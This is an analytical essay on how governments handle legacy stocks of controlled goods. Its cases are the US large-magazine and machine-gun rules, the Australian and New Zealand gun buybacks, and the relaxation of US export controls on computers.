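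These two views can be reconciled. A longer ban could have worked if the stock had been shrinking, but with imports open it may not have been. A bill in the 2001–2003 Congress would have banned imports of large magazines and ended the right to transfer pre-ban ones (LegiList, *HR 1922*), but Congress didn't pass it. Banning imports in 1994 would have been much easier than recovering the magazines later, and it would have taken nothing from existing American owners.

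Even if the ban had fully succeeded, it would have had a limited effect on ordinary gun crime. In a study of handgun attacks in Jersey City, about 3% of gunfire incidents involved more than ten shots, and these accounted for nearly 5% of the gunshot victims. Koper and colleagues treat 5% as a reasonable upper limit on the reduction the ban could achieve, since some attackers would reload. Based on 2000 figures, a 1% reduction would still have meant almost 600 fewer people shot in a year.

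### Later research and state laws

Later research has concentrated more on mass shootings, where large magazines seem to matter most. Of fifteen especially deadly or injurious shootings between 1984 and 1993, the six with assault weapons or large magazines averaged 29 victims, and the other nine averaged 13. The University of Vermont's *Assault Weapons and Large Capacity Magazines* (2025) still cites the 2004 study of the federal ban, along with a 2019 article by Louis Klarevas, Andrew Conner and David Hemenway, which found that mass shootings with many deaths were more common in states without bans on large magazines. In its *Large Capacity Ammunition Magazines Policy Summary*, the gun-control group Giffords similarly reports 48% fewer mass shootings in states that ban large magazines.

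Comparisons between states are weak evidence about any single law, because states that ban large magazines usually have other strict gun laws and often have fewer gun owners. They are even weaker evidence for exempting old stock and waiting, because some states with bans have restricted existing owners much more than Congress did, and those extra restrictions could explain a lower rate of mass shootings there.

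Maryland, for example, banned assault pistols a few months before the federal law and barred owners from transferring the exempt ones. It applied the same rule to magazines holding more than 20 rounds. Massachusetts added its own conditions for possessing and transferring large magazines. California went furthest when its voters withdrew the exemption for large magazines, the change at issue in *Duncan v. Bonta*.

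Colorado has tried to make its magazine ban easier to enforce by controlling the guns instead. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB 25-003* (2025) regulates the manufacture, transfer, sale and purchase of certain semiautomatic firearms. It is aimed at people acquiring these guns rather than existing owners. A large magazine is of little use without a gun that takes it, and guns have serial numbers and are usually sold through dealers who record the sale.

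## Freezing and registering the stock: US machine guns since 1986

In 1986, eight years before the assault weapons ban, Congress put a much tighter restriction on machine guns, which keep firing for as long as the shooter holds the trigger. Private owners may keep and transfer only the guns that someone lawfully possessed before 19 May 1986. Congress could freeze this stock fairly easily because the government had kept a register of machine guns since 1934. The government had no register of the large magazines that Congress exempted in 1994.

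### From a tax to a freeze

The National Firearms Act of 1934 covered machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and a few other weapons that Congress associated with gangsters. Owners had to register these weapons and pay $200 whenever they made or transferred one. The tax roughly equalled the price of the weapon, and Congress set it that high to discourage sales, as ATF's *National Firearms Act (NFA)* explains. The tax on machine guns is still $200. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $4,200 by 2022.

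Anyone who registered an illegally held gun was in effect confessing, because the Treasury could pass the information to state authorities. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that people prosecuted for failing to register could use the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination as a full defence, which made the Act almost unenforceable.

Congress repaired the registration law in 1968. It barred prosecutors from using a registration as evidence of any offence committed up to that point, and it gave owners a 30-day amnesty, ending on 1 December, to register weapons without penalty. Private owners have had no way to legalise an unregistered weapon since then, according to *National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record* (2007), a review by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Owners registered 58,904 weapons during the amnesty, Larson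 reports in the collectors' magazine *Small Arms Review*. Many others didn't come forward because they hadn't heard about the amnesty or didn't trust the government, Iannamico writes in the same magazine.

For nearly 18 more years, licensed makers could still register new machine guns and sell them to the public. The 1986 law stopped this.

### The rush to register

Manufacturers who knew the deadline was coming worked overtime to make and register guns, according to Iannamico, and prices doubled overnight when it passed. Some makers registered only parts, such as the auto sear, a small component that lets a semiautomatic rifle fire automatically. An auto sear legally counts as a machine gun by itself, and its owner can move it from one suitable rifle to another.

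In one case described in court records, Daniel Hunter, a licensed dealer in Michigan, registered about 1,700 machine guns just before the deadline, including 75 on 5 May and 461 conversion kits on 7 May. An ATF agent looked at the inventory and recommended refusing the registrations, but ATF overlooked the advice and approved them. One of Hunter's co-defendants later described the items as scrap metal parts. Hunter's registrations equal almost 1% of the privately transferable machine guns that ATF counted in 2007.

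Prosecutors alleged that Hunter's paperwork then served as cover for new guns. Judge Rosen's pretrial ruling in *United States v. Hunter* (1994) summarizes the indictment. In 1987 a Wisconsin dealer had four unregistered receivers, the part of a gun that legally counts as the gun. Hunter got ATF's approval to transfer four receivers under his own serial numbers, but according to the indictment he supplied only the paperwork and never saw the Wisconsin receivers. An Ohio dealer then agreed to build guns from the Wisconsin receivers and mark them with Hunter's serial numbers.

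These were allegations, but they show how someone could use a closed registry to pass off new guns as grandfathered ones. If officials don't check that each entry matches a finished item on the day the list closes, the spare entries become valuable to anyone who can make the item later.

### How a transfer works

The seller of a registered machine gun files a Form 4 with ATF, along with the buyer's fingerprints and photograph and the $200 tax. ATF runs a background check and must approve the form before the gun changes hands. The buyer keeps the approved form as proof of registration. Heirs can receive a gun from an estate without paying the tax. Anyone caught with an unregistered gun, or one registered to somebody else, faces up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

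The wait for approval used to be a considerable deterrent. Paper Form 4 applications took an average of 168 days in 2020. *Silencer Saturday #442*, from The Firearm Blog, reports that by July 2026 the averages ranged from 6 to 31 days, depending on the type of applicant and whether they filed online. Those averages cover every kind of weapon under the Act, and most of the applications are for silencers.

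Few machine guns change hands each year. Form 4 applications from 2016 to 2020 covered 28,860 of them, an average of about 5,800 a year, or roughly 3% of the private stock.

### How many are left

The usual starting figure is about 250,000 transferable machine guns in May 1986. Brown's *182,619*, an article for a collectors' association, repeats this estimate without a source. Its title is the number ATF found when it audited the registry in November 2007. The same association later obtained a newer count through a freedom-of-information request, and the firearms news site The Truth About Guns published it. ATF's *Data & Statistics* gives the most recent figure.

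| Date | Transferable machine guns | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 1986 | About 250,000 | Unsourced estimate |
| November 2007 | 182,619 | ATF audit |
| February 2016 | 175,977 | ATF reply to an information request |
| June 2025 | About 234,718 | ATF website |

Between the 2007 and 2016 counts, the stock fell by 6,642 guns in just over eight years, or about 800 a year. That is about 0.45% of the stock annually, and at that rate half the guns would still be on the list after roughly 150 years. A single event can noticeably change the annual loss. Brown describes a widow who asked ATF to collect and destroy her husband's nearly 100 guns, which would be about an eighth of a typical year's losses.

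The other two figures don't fit this rate. If there were 250,000 guns in 1986, the stock must have shrunk by almost 1.5% a year until 2007, three times as fast as afterwards. Owners may have been more careless when the guns were cheaper, but the estimate could also be too high. The 2025 count is a third higher than the 2016 count, although the law allows no additions.

ATF probably counted different things in different years. The 2016 reply listed about 491,000 machine guns of all kinds, including those held by dealers and government bodies. The 2025 total, 2,382,403, is almost five times as large and includes guns that have left the country. New production explains part of this increase, since manufacturers and importers listed about 572,000 machine guns on their registration forms from 2016 to 2020. But new production can't add to the number of transferable guns. ATF warns that its transferable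 count may include guns that no longer work or are held by government bodies or people abroad.

Even the 2007 and 2016 counts may not be comparable. The 2016 figure came with a warning about errors from manual entry, and an error of 4% would account for the whole decline. The registry also omits losses that nobody reports. Larson cites an internal 1981 report in which ATF acknowledged that many weapons were still registered to people who would have been 112 years old and whom it knew to be dead. So 0.45% is the rate at which guns leave the records, and owners may be losing or scrapping them faster.

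### Errors in the registry

The inspector general's 2007 review followed complaints to Congress that mistakes in the registry could send innocent owners to prison. It surveyed 299 ATF investigators who inspect licensed gun businesses. Of these, 46.5% said they found a mismatch between the registry and a business's inventory "always" or "most of the time". On the source of the error, 44.4% said it was usually or always the registry, and 2% said it was usually the business.

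One wrong entry in an inventory of hundreds would count as a mismatch, so this figure isn't an error rate for individual guns. The survey also covered all the weapons under the Act, not just machine guns. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General also found faults in the software. Searches could miss old records with blank fields, the system could create two records for one weapon, and a change to one gun on a form could alter the entries for every other gun on it. ATF had 61 reports of discrepancies waiting for correction, and only one employee was working on them, part-time.

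The review found no case in which a registry error led to a wrongful prosecution or seizure. Owners' copies of their approved forms probably helped, because inspectors could usually settle a discrepancy on the spot if the business had its paperwork. About one discrepancy in four needed further research by ATF staff.

Almost all applications now arrive electronically, which should reduce typing errors in new records. Electronic filing does not correct mistakes in old records, and all transferable machine guns date from the era of paper forms.

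### Prices

The best price series comes from the Machine Gun Price Guide, which collects figures from dealers, auctions and gun shows. Davies (2018), in *This Machine Gun Merchant Sold Hundreds of Fully Automatic Weapons Last Year*, reports that a Thompson M1 submachine gun rose from about $9,000 in 2004 to almost $27,000 in July 2017. US consumer prices rose by about 30% over the same period. A Heckler & Koch MP5 went from almost $12,000 in 2003 to $42,000. Iannamico recalls that a MAC-10, one of the cheapest models, cost less than $125 before the freeze. Its price more than doubled between 2011 and 2017 to over $8,000, and one sold more recently for $10,025, according to LSB Auctions' *Transferable Military Armament Corp Ingram M10 MAC-10 .45 ACP Machine Gun*.

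Much of this value lies in the registration. Sellers once advertised AR-15 auto sears for as little as $29. Rock Island Auction Company describes a registered auto sear as an aluminium block with a serial number and some paperwork, and gives a sale price of $37,000.

The supply has hardly changed since 1986, so growing demand must explain most of the price increase since 2004. Iannamico credits the internet, where many people learned that they could legally own a machine gun and where to find one. Manufacturers of ordinary goods would have responded by making more. Machine-gun buyers also lacked the large surplus and legal substitutes that assault rifle buyers had after the 1994 ban.

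A freeze can also help preserve the stock by making old goods more valuable. Few people will throw away or neglect a gun worth as much as a car, and Davies found that some buyers leave theirs in the dealer's vault as investments.

### Crime, screening and the freeze

Criminals seem to use registered machine guns very rarely. The gun-rights site GunCite lists two known homicides, both in Ohio. A police officer committed one, and the other may not have involved a legally owned gun. The site also reports that an ATF director told Congress he knew of fewer than ten crimes with legally owned machine guns. The criminologist Gary Kleck, who cited that testimony, thought some of these might have been paperwork offences, such as moving a gun to another state without notice. GunCite has an interest in reporting a low number, but many such crimes would probably have attracted attention.

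The freeze should not get all the credit for this. Owners had to register their guns and pay the tax for half a century before 1986, and background checks would keep out many dangerous buyers even if the supply were unlimited. Researchers would need to compare crimes with registered guns before and after 1986 to isolate the effect of the freeze, but too few cases are known.

Silencers give some idea of what the freeze itself did. Their buyers need the same federal approval, but makers can register unlimited new ones. The registry held about 150,000 silencers in November 2006 and 6.5 million by mid-2026. Machine guns might not have become as popular, but private owners would surely have bought many more without the freeze. Even if nearly all of these owners were law-abiding, thieves would have had more guns to steal, so the freeze probably prevented some crime. Screening accounts for much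 of the good record of the machine guns already in private hands.

### New machine guns outside the registry

A closed registry controls only the items on it, and people can use small, cheap devices to convert ordinary semiautomatic guns into illegal machine guns. A "Glock switch" fits on the back of a pistol, and a "swift link" goes inside a rifle. Each device is legally a machine gun even before anyone installs it, according to CBS News' *ATF targets rise of "swift links," illegal gun conversion devices*.

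Police recovered more than 5,800 of these devices in 2023, about seven times the number of registered guns that left the records each year between 2007 and 2016. ATF reported in January 2025 that recoveries in crimes had risen 784% since 2019. Better recording may explain part of the increase, because ATF introduced a separate tracing category for the devices only in 2023, according to CBS News. The Justice Department set up a task force on the devices in September 2024.

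Even before the freeze, ATF seized 539 illegal machine guns in 1984 and 2,042 in 1985, according to the Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group. The freeze was never likely to stop this supply, since people who convert guns illegally don't apply to register them. A freeze works best for goods that are difficult to make, and conversion devices are easy to make.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Congress abolished the $200 tax on silencers and short-barrelled guns from January 2026 but kept it for machine guns. In *Transferring Machine Guns Between Qualified Licensees* (May 2026), ATF proposed to relax the rules for machine guns made after the freeze. Dealers who want them as demonstration samples would no longer have to justify the number of samples or show that they could fill later orders. ATF acknowledges that dishonest dealers or police officers can misuse the procedure, but thinks the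 current rules go beyond the statute. Private buyers would still be limited to the old stock.

In West Virginia, *Senate Bill 1071* (Rose and Maynard, 2026) would have gone much further by creating a state office to buy new machine guns and sell them to qualified members of the public. The bill relied on the 1986 law's exemption for transfers "to or by" a state. Randy Smith, the president of the state Senate, stopped it because he expected the House of Delegates to reject it and opponents to challenge it in court, News From The States reported. Its sponsor conceded in early March that it was effectively dead, according to WV MetroNews' *Machine gun legislation gets jammed up in West Virginia Senate* (2026). A Kentucky legislator introduced a nearly identical bill, TheBlaze reported. If a state passed such a law and the courts upheld it, its residents could buy new machine guns for the first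 time since 1986, and the old ones would probably lose much of their value.

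## Buying back and prohibiting: Australia in 1996 and New Zealand in 2019

Ending the exemption avoids several problems that American officials had with exempt guns. The legacy stock shrinks within months, which neither American law achieved. The same rule applies to every owner, and nobody gets a windfall as registered machine-gun owners did. Police who find a banned rifle don't need to know how old it is, and smugglers can't pass off a new one as exempt. But the government has to find the guns and persuade owners to give them up, and it usually has to pay.

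Buying guns back without banning them seems to do little. Leigh and Neill (2010), in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?*, cite studies of voluntary buybacks in Seattle and St. Louis that found little or no effect on deaths or violent crime. They also give the economist Steven Levitt's reasons for expecting this: people who volunteer a gun are the least likely to misuse it, they can easily buy another, and the programmes are small. Australia and New Zealand made it a crime to keep the banned guns, stopped most people from replacing them, and bought them back nationwide.

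### The Australian agreement of 1996

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later the federal, state and territory governments agreed to ban semiautomatic rifles, semiautomatic shotguns and pump-action shotguns, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997). Some farmers and pest controllers could still get licences for the less powerful banned types. The National Firearms Agreement also required owners to register every gun and to give a valid reason other than self-defence for having one. The governments' police ministers had discussed most of these measures in 1987, 1990 and 1991 without reaching agreement.

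Parliament paid for the buyback by raising the Medicare levy, an income tax that helps fund public health care, by 0.2 percentage points for one year. It expected to collect about A$500 million. Owners received about A$304 million, roughly A$475 a gun. The states received A$57 million for running the scheme, and another A$4 million was spent on publicity. When the auditors reported, officials had not yet valued the 480 claims dealers had filed for lost business.

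Most states collected guns from 1 October 1996 to 30 September 1997. They used a common price schedule to stop owners from taking their guns to whichever state paid most. Officials based the prices on values in March 1996, using magazine advertisements, importers' prices and advice from retailers. The schedule gave new and used prices for about 340 weapons, and the states later suggested about 200 more.

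The buyback's price schedule didn't cover weapons that were already illegal, because officials hadn't expected anyone to hand them in. But owners brought in machine guns, grenade launchers and aircraft cannon. A federal office told the states it would reimburse them for all prohibited firearms, without checking whether the law allowed this. The Northern Territory then paid about A$20,000 each for Second World War aircraft cannon, while Queensland paid about A$2,500 for the same type. Tasmania paid a dealer for five tonnes of machine-gun parts, a claim its officials had valued at about A$2 million.

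The Australian National Audit Office estimated that at least A$7.5 million was spent on weapons and parts outside the original law. This was only about 2.5% of the compensation, but Parliament had to pass a second law to cover it. South Australia and Western Australia avoided the problem by accepting such weapons without paying for them.

### How much of the stock Australia removed

The auditors counted about 640,000 surrendered guns, and the state figures that Leigh and Neill use add up to 659,690. The criminologists Peter Reuter and Jenny Mouzos estimated in 2003 that the surrendered guns were about a fifth of all guns in the country. In Victoria, the only state to publish a breakdown, nearly half of the surrendered guns were low-powered .22 rifles and almost all the rest were shotguns.

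The share of banned guns that owners surrendered is harder to estimate. The states together guessed that Australians had 1.5 million of them, which would put compliance at about 43%. But some states had no register, and officials acknowledged that the guess was shaky. In a government telephone survey in mid-1997, with several months of the buyback still to go, just under three-quarters of the people who had owned a banned gun claimed to have handed in all of theirs. The survey may overstate compliance, because people who were illegally keeping a gun had a reason not to tell an interviewer.

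Reuter and Mouzos estimated compliance at about 50% in New South Wales and Queensland, 70% in Victoria and 90% in Tasmania. These figures are also imprecise. Victoria was the only state that already registered firearms, so Tasmania's higher figure suggests that willingness to comply mattered as well as registration records.

Leigh and Neill also report that the buyback nearly halved the share of households with a gun, citing crime surveys that found guns in 15% of households in 1992 and 8% in 2000. This is doubtful because the government's 1997 survey found guns in about 14% of households after owners had surrendered some 450,000 guns.

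Australia could prevent the guns from being replaced quickly. It had no manufacturers supplying the retail market, and imports fell from about 50,000 guns a year before 1996 to about 30,000 afterwards. Even if every imported gun had gone to a civilian and none had worn out, the total stock would have taken about twenty years to recover.

### Whether the buyback saved lives

Australia's gun suicide rate fell by 65% between 1995 and 2006, and its gun homicide rate fell by 59%. But homicides without guns also fell by 59%, and gun deaths had been declining since about 1988, so the national figures can't show that the buyback was responsible.

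Leigh and Neill compared states and territories to get around this problem. Tasmanians surrendered 7,302 guns per 100,000 residents, while people in the Australian Capital Territory surrendered only 1,698. If removing guns prevents deaths, gun deaths should have fallen most in the places that gave up the most guns per resident. Anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a recession, would not explain differences between these places.

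"Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives? Evidence from Panel Data" estimated that removing 3,500 guns per 100,000 people cut gun suicides by close to 80%, with no significant effect on deaths by other means. The estimate for gun homicides was similar in size but much less certain, partly because Australia had only about 76 gun homicides a year in 1990–95, compared with about 450 gun suicides.

The 80% figure is hard to take literally. The 3,500 guns are close to the national average, so the estimated effect is larger than the entire national fall in gun suicides. This implies that gun suicides would have risen without the buyback, after years of decline. The comparison also rests on only eight states and territories. Those with the most guns tended to have the loosest laws beforehand, so the new rules on licensing and storage probably changed more there. Leigh and Neill accept that they may be measuring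 the effect of the whole agreement.

Deaths by type of gun give their conclusion some support. Between 1990–95 and 1998–2003, the rate of suicide with rifles and shotguns fell by 52%, while suicide with handguns, which the buyback hardly covered, rose by 18%. Homicides followed the same pattern, although the handgun numbers were small and the records often don't specify the type of gun.

Leigh and Neill review other studies of national trends over time. Chapman and colleagues (2006) found evidence of a decline in gun suicides after the agreement, and perhaps in gun homicides. Baker and McPhedran (2007) obtained similar results but interpreted them very differently. They pointed to a rise in suicides by other means from 1996 to 1998 as a possible sign that people had switched methods. Lee and Suardi (2010) looked for a sudden break in the figures at 1997 and found none.

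These studies disagree mainly about what would have happened without the new laws. If gun deaths would have kept falling at the old pace, the buyback explains much less of the later decline. Because owners surrendered their guns over a full year, any effect may have been gradual, and a test for a sudden break could miss it. *Declines in the Lethality of Suicide Attempts* found that suicide attempts with guns began falling before the buyback, but still gave reduced access to guns as the most plausible explanation.

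Earlier state laws could account for some of that early decline. Victoria tightened its rules around 1988, and Ozanne-Smith and colleagues (2004) found that gun deaths then fell faster there than in the rest of Australia. After 1997, they fell faster in the rest of the country. But the researchers assumed that the national agreement did not affect the availability of guns in Victoria, where people surrendered more than 200,000.

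Comparing Australia with other countries gives almost the opposite result to comparing its states. The review *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* describes a study that compared Australia with an artificial country, a weighted mix of 28 real ones. The study found a significant fall in homicide after the buyback but no significant effect on suicide. Some other change in Australia could have produced this result. Comparing states avoids that problem but can't detect a benefit that was equal in all of them. A reduction in gun suicides still seems better supported than a fall in homicide, since the figures by type of gun also support it, but its size is very uncertain.

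Supporters of the agreement often cite the decline in mass shootings. Chapman and colleagues counted thirteen in Australia from 1979 to 1996 and none in the next ten years. At the earlier rate, Australia would have had about seven in that decade. If such attacks were independent, the chance of having none would be less than one in a thousand, but they may cluster, which would make a long gap less surprising.

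*A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"* questions how many of the thirteen attacks the ban could have prevented. By its count, six were sprees that someone could have carried out with any type of gun, and five of the other seven involved guns that the agreement didn't ban. If only the remaining two are relevant, there was about a one-in-three chance of a decade without another such attack even if the ban had no effect. This criticism of the ban is fair, but the agreement also made licences harder to get, which might have stopped some attackers whatever gun they wanted.

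### New Zealand's ban and buyback

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Six days later, with very little notice, the government tightened controls on many semiautomatic guns, and Parliament passed a ban on 11 April. Owners could hand in guns, magazines and parts for payment from 20 June to 20 December, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020). After the deadline, people who kept banned guns risked prosecution and up to five years in prison, RNZ (2019) reported.

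New Zealand's police consulted Australian police and brought in two Australians to help. On their advice, the scheme covered magazines as well as guns. It also let people who had no licence hand in guns without being prosecuted, but didn't pay them. Nearly 9% of the guns came in through this unpaid amnesty.

The accounting firm KPMG set a base price for each make and model, using market values from just before the attack. The price list grew from 314 models in June to 454 in October. Owners received 95%, 70% or 25% of the base price, depending on the gun's condition. Assessors judged 58% of the guns to be new or nearly new and only 2% to be in poor condition.

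Owners had two ways to keep a gun legally. An approved gunsmith could permanently alter it to comply with the law, with a subsidy of up to NZ$300. Pest controllers, collectors, museums and a few others could apply for permission to keep one unaltered. By 13 February 2020 the police had received 1,750 applications and refused 117, and most were still undecided.

By the same date, owners had handed in or modified 61,332 guns and, according to RNZ, surrendered 194,245 parts. The police expected to pay about NZ$120 million in compensation and up to NZ$35 million for administration, or about NZ$2,500 a gun in total. They had budgeted only NZ$18 million for administration before they knew what the computer system would cost, basing that figure partly on Australia's costs scaled to New Zealand's population. The NZ$35 million estimate excludes the time of ordinary officers who helped at collection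 events.

New Zealand's second buyback, in 2021, covered pump-action rifles and some other items. RNZ (2021) reported that the police expected 2,200 to 2,800 guns but collected 1,078. The scheme cost NZ$6.2 million, including just over NZ$2.4 million paid to owners.

### Why nobody knows the compliance rate

The compliance rate is the share of the country's banned guns that were handed in or modified, but New Zealand had no register of most guns from which to calculate it. It had once kept a paper register, but a check in 1973 found errors in 66% of the entries, and officials decided that it wasn't worth the cost. From 1983 the law concentrated on licensing owners, and the police recorded only pistols and certain restricted weapons.

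In 2019 the police therefore had to estimate how many guns New Zealanders owned and guess what share of them the ban covered. They estimated a total of about 1.2 million, and their guesses for the share ranged from 5% to 20%.

| Police estimate, 2019 | Banned guns | Compliance with 61,332 handed in or modified |
|---|---|---|
| March, low | 54,910 | 112% |
| April, low | 60,000 | 102% |
| March, high | 172,525 | 36% |
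| April, high | 240,000 | 26% |

Both low estimates must be wrong, because owners can't surrender more guns than exist. If the highest estimate is right, nearly 179,000 banned guns were neither surrendered nor altered. Counting the guns that owners were allowed to keep would raise all four rates slightly.

The opposition's police spokesperson, Brett Hudson, complained that the police and customs both recorded imported guns but had never reconciled their records, according to Scoop, a site that publishes press releases. The New Zealand Institute of Economic Research, which reviewed the estimates for the police, thought that such data could improve the estimates at considerable cost, but that confidence in them would stay low. Import categories didn't match the banned types, and owners could easily turn a permitted gun into a prohibited one by changing its parts, so even a perfect count of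 imports would not have shown how many prohibited guns there were.

The police did have records of military-style semiautomatics, which owners could keep only with a special endorsement on their licence. Of 15,037 such guns, owners had handed in 10,009 by 20 February 2020, and another 4,211 were being processed. The police could therefore account for 95%, leaving 817. Like the US machine-gun registry, these records had faults, and the total had varied between 13,175 and 15,037.

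The 95% can't be generalized to other guns, because the police telephoned the endorsed owners, who knew that their guns were on a list. Other owners could keep quiet with much less risk.

The Office of the Auditor-General reviewed how well the police ran the scheme, not its effect on crime, and couldn't say whether it had been good value for money. The Council of Licensed Firearms Owners took this as proof that the government had no evidence for its safety claims (Scoop's *A-G Report Says No Evidence To Back Up Safety Claims*). The review recommended a separate evaluation of public safety, and in 2022 the police reported progress towards a framework for measuring the long-term effects of gun regulation (New Zealand Police's *Progress in addressing audit findings from the 2019 firearms buy-back and amnesty*).

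### Owners' objections

In a compulsory buyback, the government sets the price and owners can't refuse to sell, but most owners who gave an opinion in two surveys thought they had been paid fairly. In New Zealand, 78% of the 438 people interviewed at collection events said so, and in Australia about two-thirds of shooters' association members who expressed a view were satisfied. Neither survey is representative. The New Zealand interviewers met only people who had decided to comply, and only about 8,000 of the Australian association's 70,000 members answered the questionnaire in its magazine.

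Price lists also work poorly for unusual guns. New Zealand let owners of rare or heavily customised guns apply for an individual valuation, but only from mid-September and for a non-refundable fee of NZ$138. The police raised 273 payments after owners had handed in their items. Owners who disagreed with an assessor could ask for several internal reviews before going to a judge, though the police did not explain this clearly.

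Some owners had reason not to trust the authorities with their information. In December 2019 an outside contractor changed New Zealand's buyback software without permission, and one user was able to open 436 people's records, including some bank details. The police closed the system to the public and contacted everyone affected. They also asked some endorsed owners to surrender guns the owners had already handed in.

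A deeper reason for distrust is that a register makes confiscation easier. The New Zealanders whose guns were on record had the least chance of keeping them, and owners elsewhere may conclude that they should resist registration. New Zealand's police minister, Stuart Nash, defended a proposed register as a way to keep guns out of the wrong hands (Scoop). Without a register, a government also can't show taxpayers how much of the stock it has bought.

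Owners also object that they obeyed the law and are losing their property because of a stranger's crime. Compensation addresses the financial part of this complaint, but some of the guns were family heirlooms. Supporters can reply that the ban is based on what the gun can do, and that a careful owner's good record doesn't pass to whoever steals or buys it. The permits for pest controllers and collectors soften the ban for people with a special need, but they also mean that the law treats owners differently and that the police must keep checking the guns that remain.

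### Australia after Bondi, and Canada

On 14 December 2025 attackers killed 15 people at a Jewish festival on Bondi Beach in Sydney, in Australia's deadliest mass shooting since Port Arthur. The federal parliament passed laws for a new buyback in January 2026, but the states were slower to agree than in 1996. By late August only two of the eight states and territories, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, had joined, according to Xinhua's *Australian capital joins gun buyback scheme* (2026). Money was one obstacle. The federal government covered the compensation in 1996, but under the capital territory's agreement it will pay 75% of the buyback and administrative costs, plus the full cost of destroying the guns.

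New South Wales began its buyback on 2 November (The Point's *NSW to reduce gun numbers with buyback* (2026)). It pays up to A$1,000 for guns above a new limit of four per owner, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). A second phase, from early 2027, will pay up to A$10,000 for more valuable guns.

A limit on numbers, unlike a ban on types, lets owners choose which guns to give up. Many will presumably give up the ones they use least, so the scheme could collect a lot of guns without removing the most dangerous. Compliance should be easier to measure than in 1996, since the National Firearms Agreement required states to register every gun.

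Canada banned about 1,500 models of what its government calls assault-style firearms in May 2020, before it had a way to pay for them. Under an amnesty, owners could keep the guns locked up but generally couldn't use or sell them. The government extended the amnesty several times, and in 2025 moved the end date to 30 October 2026. By then most private owners had waited more than five years to claim compensation, whereas New Zealand began buying guns ten weeks after its ban passed.

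## Releasing what can no longer be controlled: export-controlled computers and chipmaking tools

Governments sometimes release goods from control instead of trying to collect them. Until the mid-1980s, American exporters needed the Commerce Department's approval to send nearly any computer to a communist country. Personal computers made this impractical, because manufacturers around the world were producing millions of them and selling them through many dealers. In January 1985 Commerce released the first group, including the IBM PC-XT, according to *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart that the department funded. Officials kept controls on faster computers, which they feared could help an adversary design nuclear weapons, break codes or find submarines.

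### Ranking computers by speed

From 1984 the United States and Japan jointly controlled exports of the ten or so most powerful computers, which were named on a list. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A computer's MTOPS rating depended mainly on how fast its processors carried out instructions and on the length of the numbers they handled. The rating did not account for software, so two computers with the same rating could perform very differently on a given task.

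Ordinary computers soon caught up with any fixed threshold. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete. When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. Officials raised it repeatedly over the next nine years.

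| Date of change | Threshold in MTOPS | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Which computers counted as supercomputers and needed security safeguards |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Which exports to 50 countries of concern, including China, India and Russia, needed a licence |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers (after a delay), 12,300 for civilian ones | The same |
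| January 2002 | 190,000, up from 85,000 | Which exports to countries such as China, India and Russia were controlled |

The last figure, from GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), is almost a thousand times the first. GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.

### When a computer becomes uncontrollable

Goodman and colleagues argued that controls on a class of computers make sense only under three conditions. Some important military or intelligence work must require such computers, a country of concern must have the skill to do that work, and the authorities must be able to keep the computers out of its hands at a tolerable cost. The study judged the last condition by six characteristics:

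- **Size.** Small computers are easier to move and don't need special rooms or liquid cooling.
- **Age.** One manufacturer said that customers removed half of its high-end machines within four years. Many old computers are resold, and the maker may lose track of them.
- **Scalability.** A buyer can get a small, unrestricted version and add processors later. In 1994 a Silicon Graphics model cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen.
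- **Number installed.** Companies' estimates of how many units they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand.
- **Dealers.** A manufacturer that sells in bulk to dealers may not know who the final customers are.
- **Entry price.** Many universities and corporate departments can afford a computer that costs less than about $500,000.

These characteristics make control harder by degrees, and people will disagree about how much difficulty is tolerable. The researchers still used them to identify the most powerful uncontrollable computers, which in mid-1995 they judged to be the Silicon Graphics Challenge series and the Cray CS6400. Customers had installed several thousand Challenge machines, often bought through dealers, and could easily upgrade them without the manufacturer's help. From the performance of these models, the researchers calculated that the lowest workable threshold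 was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS.

The highest sensible threshold depended on what adversaries might do with the computers. One group of military research applications needed at least 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational applications, including defence against anti-ship missiles, needed about 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS would therefore have released the computers that nobody could control, while still restricting those needed for either group.

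This range would not last long. The researchers treated a model as uncontrollable about two years after its first shipment, once many customers had one and a resale market had developed. From the models entering the market in 1995, they forecast that the lowest workable threshold would reach about 7,500 MTOPS in 1997, too high to protect applications that needed only 7,000. They expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade and recommended a review at least once a year.

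*Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for the policy that Clinton announced in October 1995, which set a new threshold of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in countries of concern. GAO's 1998 testimony, *Export Controls*, questioned the evidence, finding that these countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. This doesn't refute the Stanford argument, which was mostly about American computers leaking through dealers and resale. But it means that American exports were creating much of the stock that officials then called uncontrollable, so each relaxation could help justify the next.

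Officials also began relaxing controls before the stock had built up. GAO told Congress in 2000 that the government had relied on manufacturers' descriptions of their next mass-produced processors rather than actual sales. Under the Stanford criteria, a computer that nobody has bought yet is still controllable. GAO couldn't assess the 1999 increase because the government hadn't clearly defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

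### Conditions on computers already sold

Buyers of supercomputers often had to accept conditions on their use, which could include round-the-clock surveillance, software that recorded the computer's activity, and limits on who could go near it. India's weather bureau got a Cray X-MP under such safeguards (in 1986, according to Goodman and colleagues), but the country's scientists couldn't use it.

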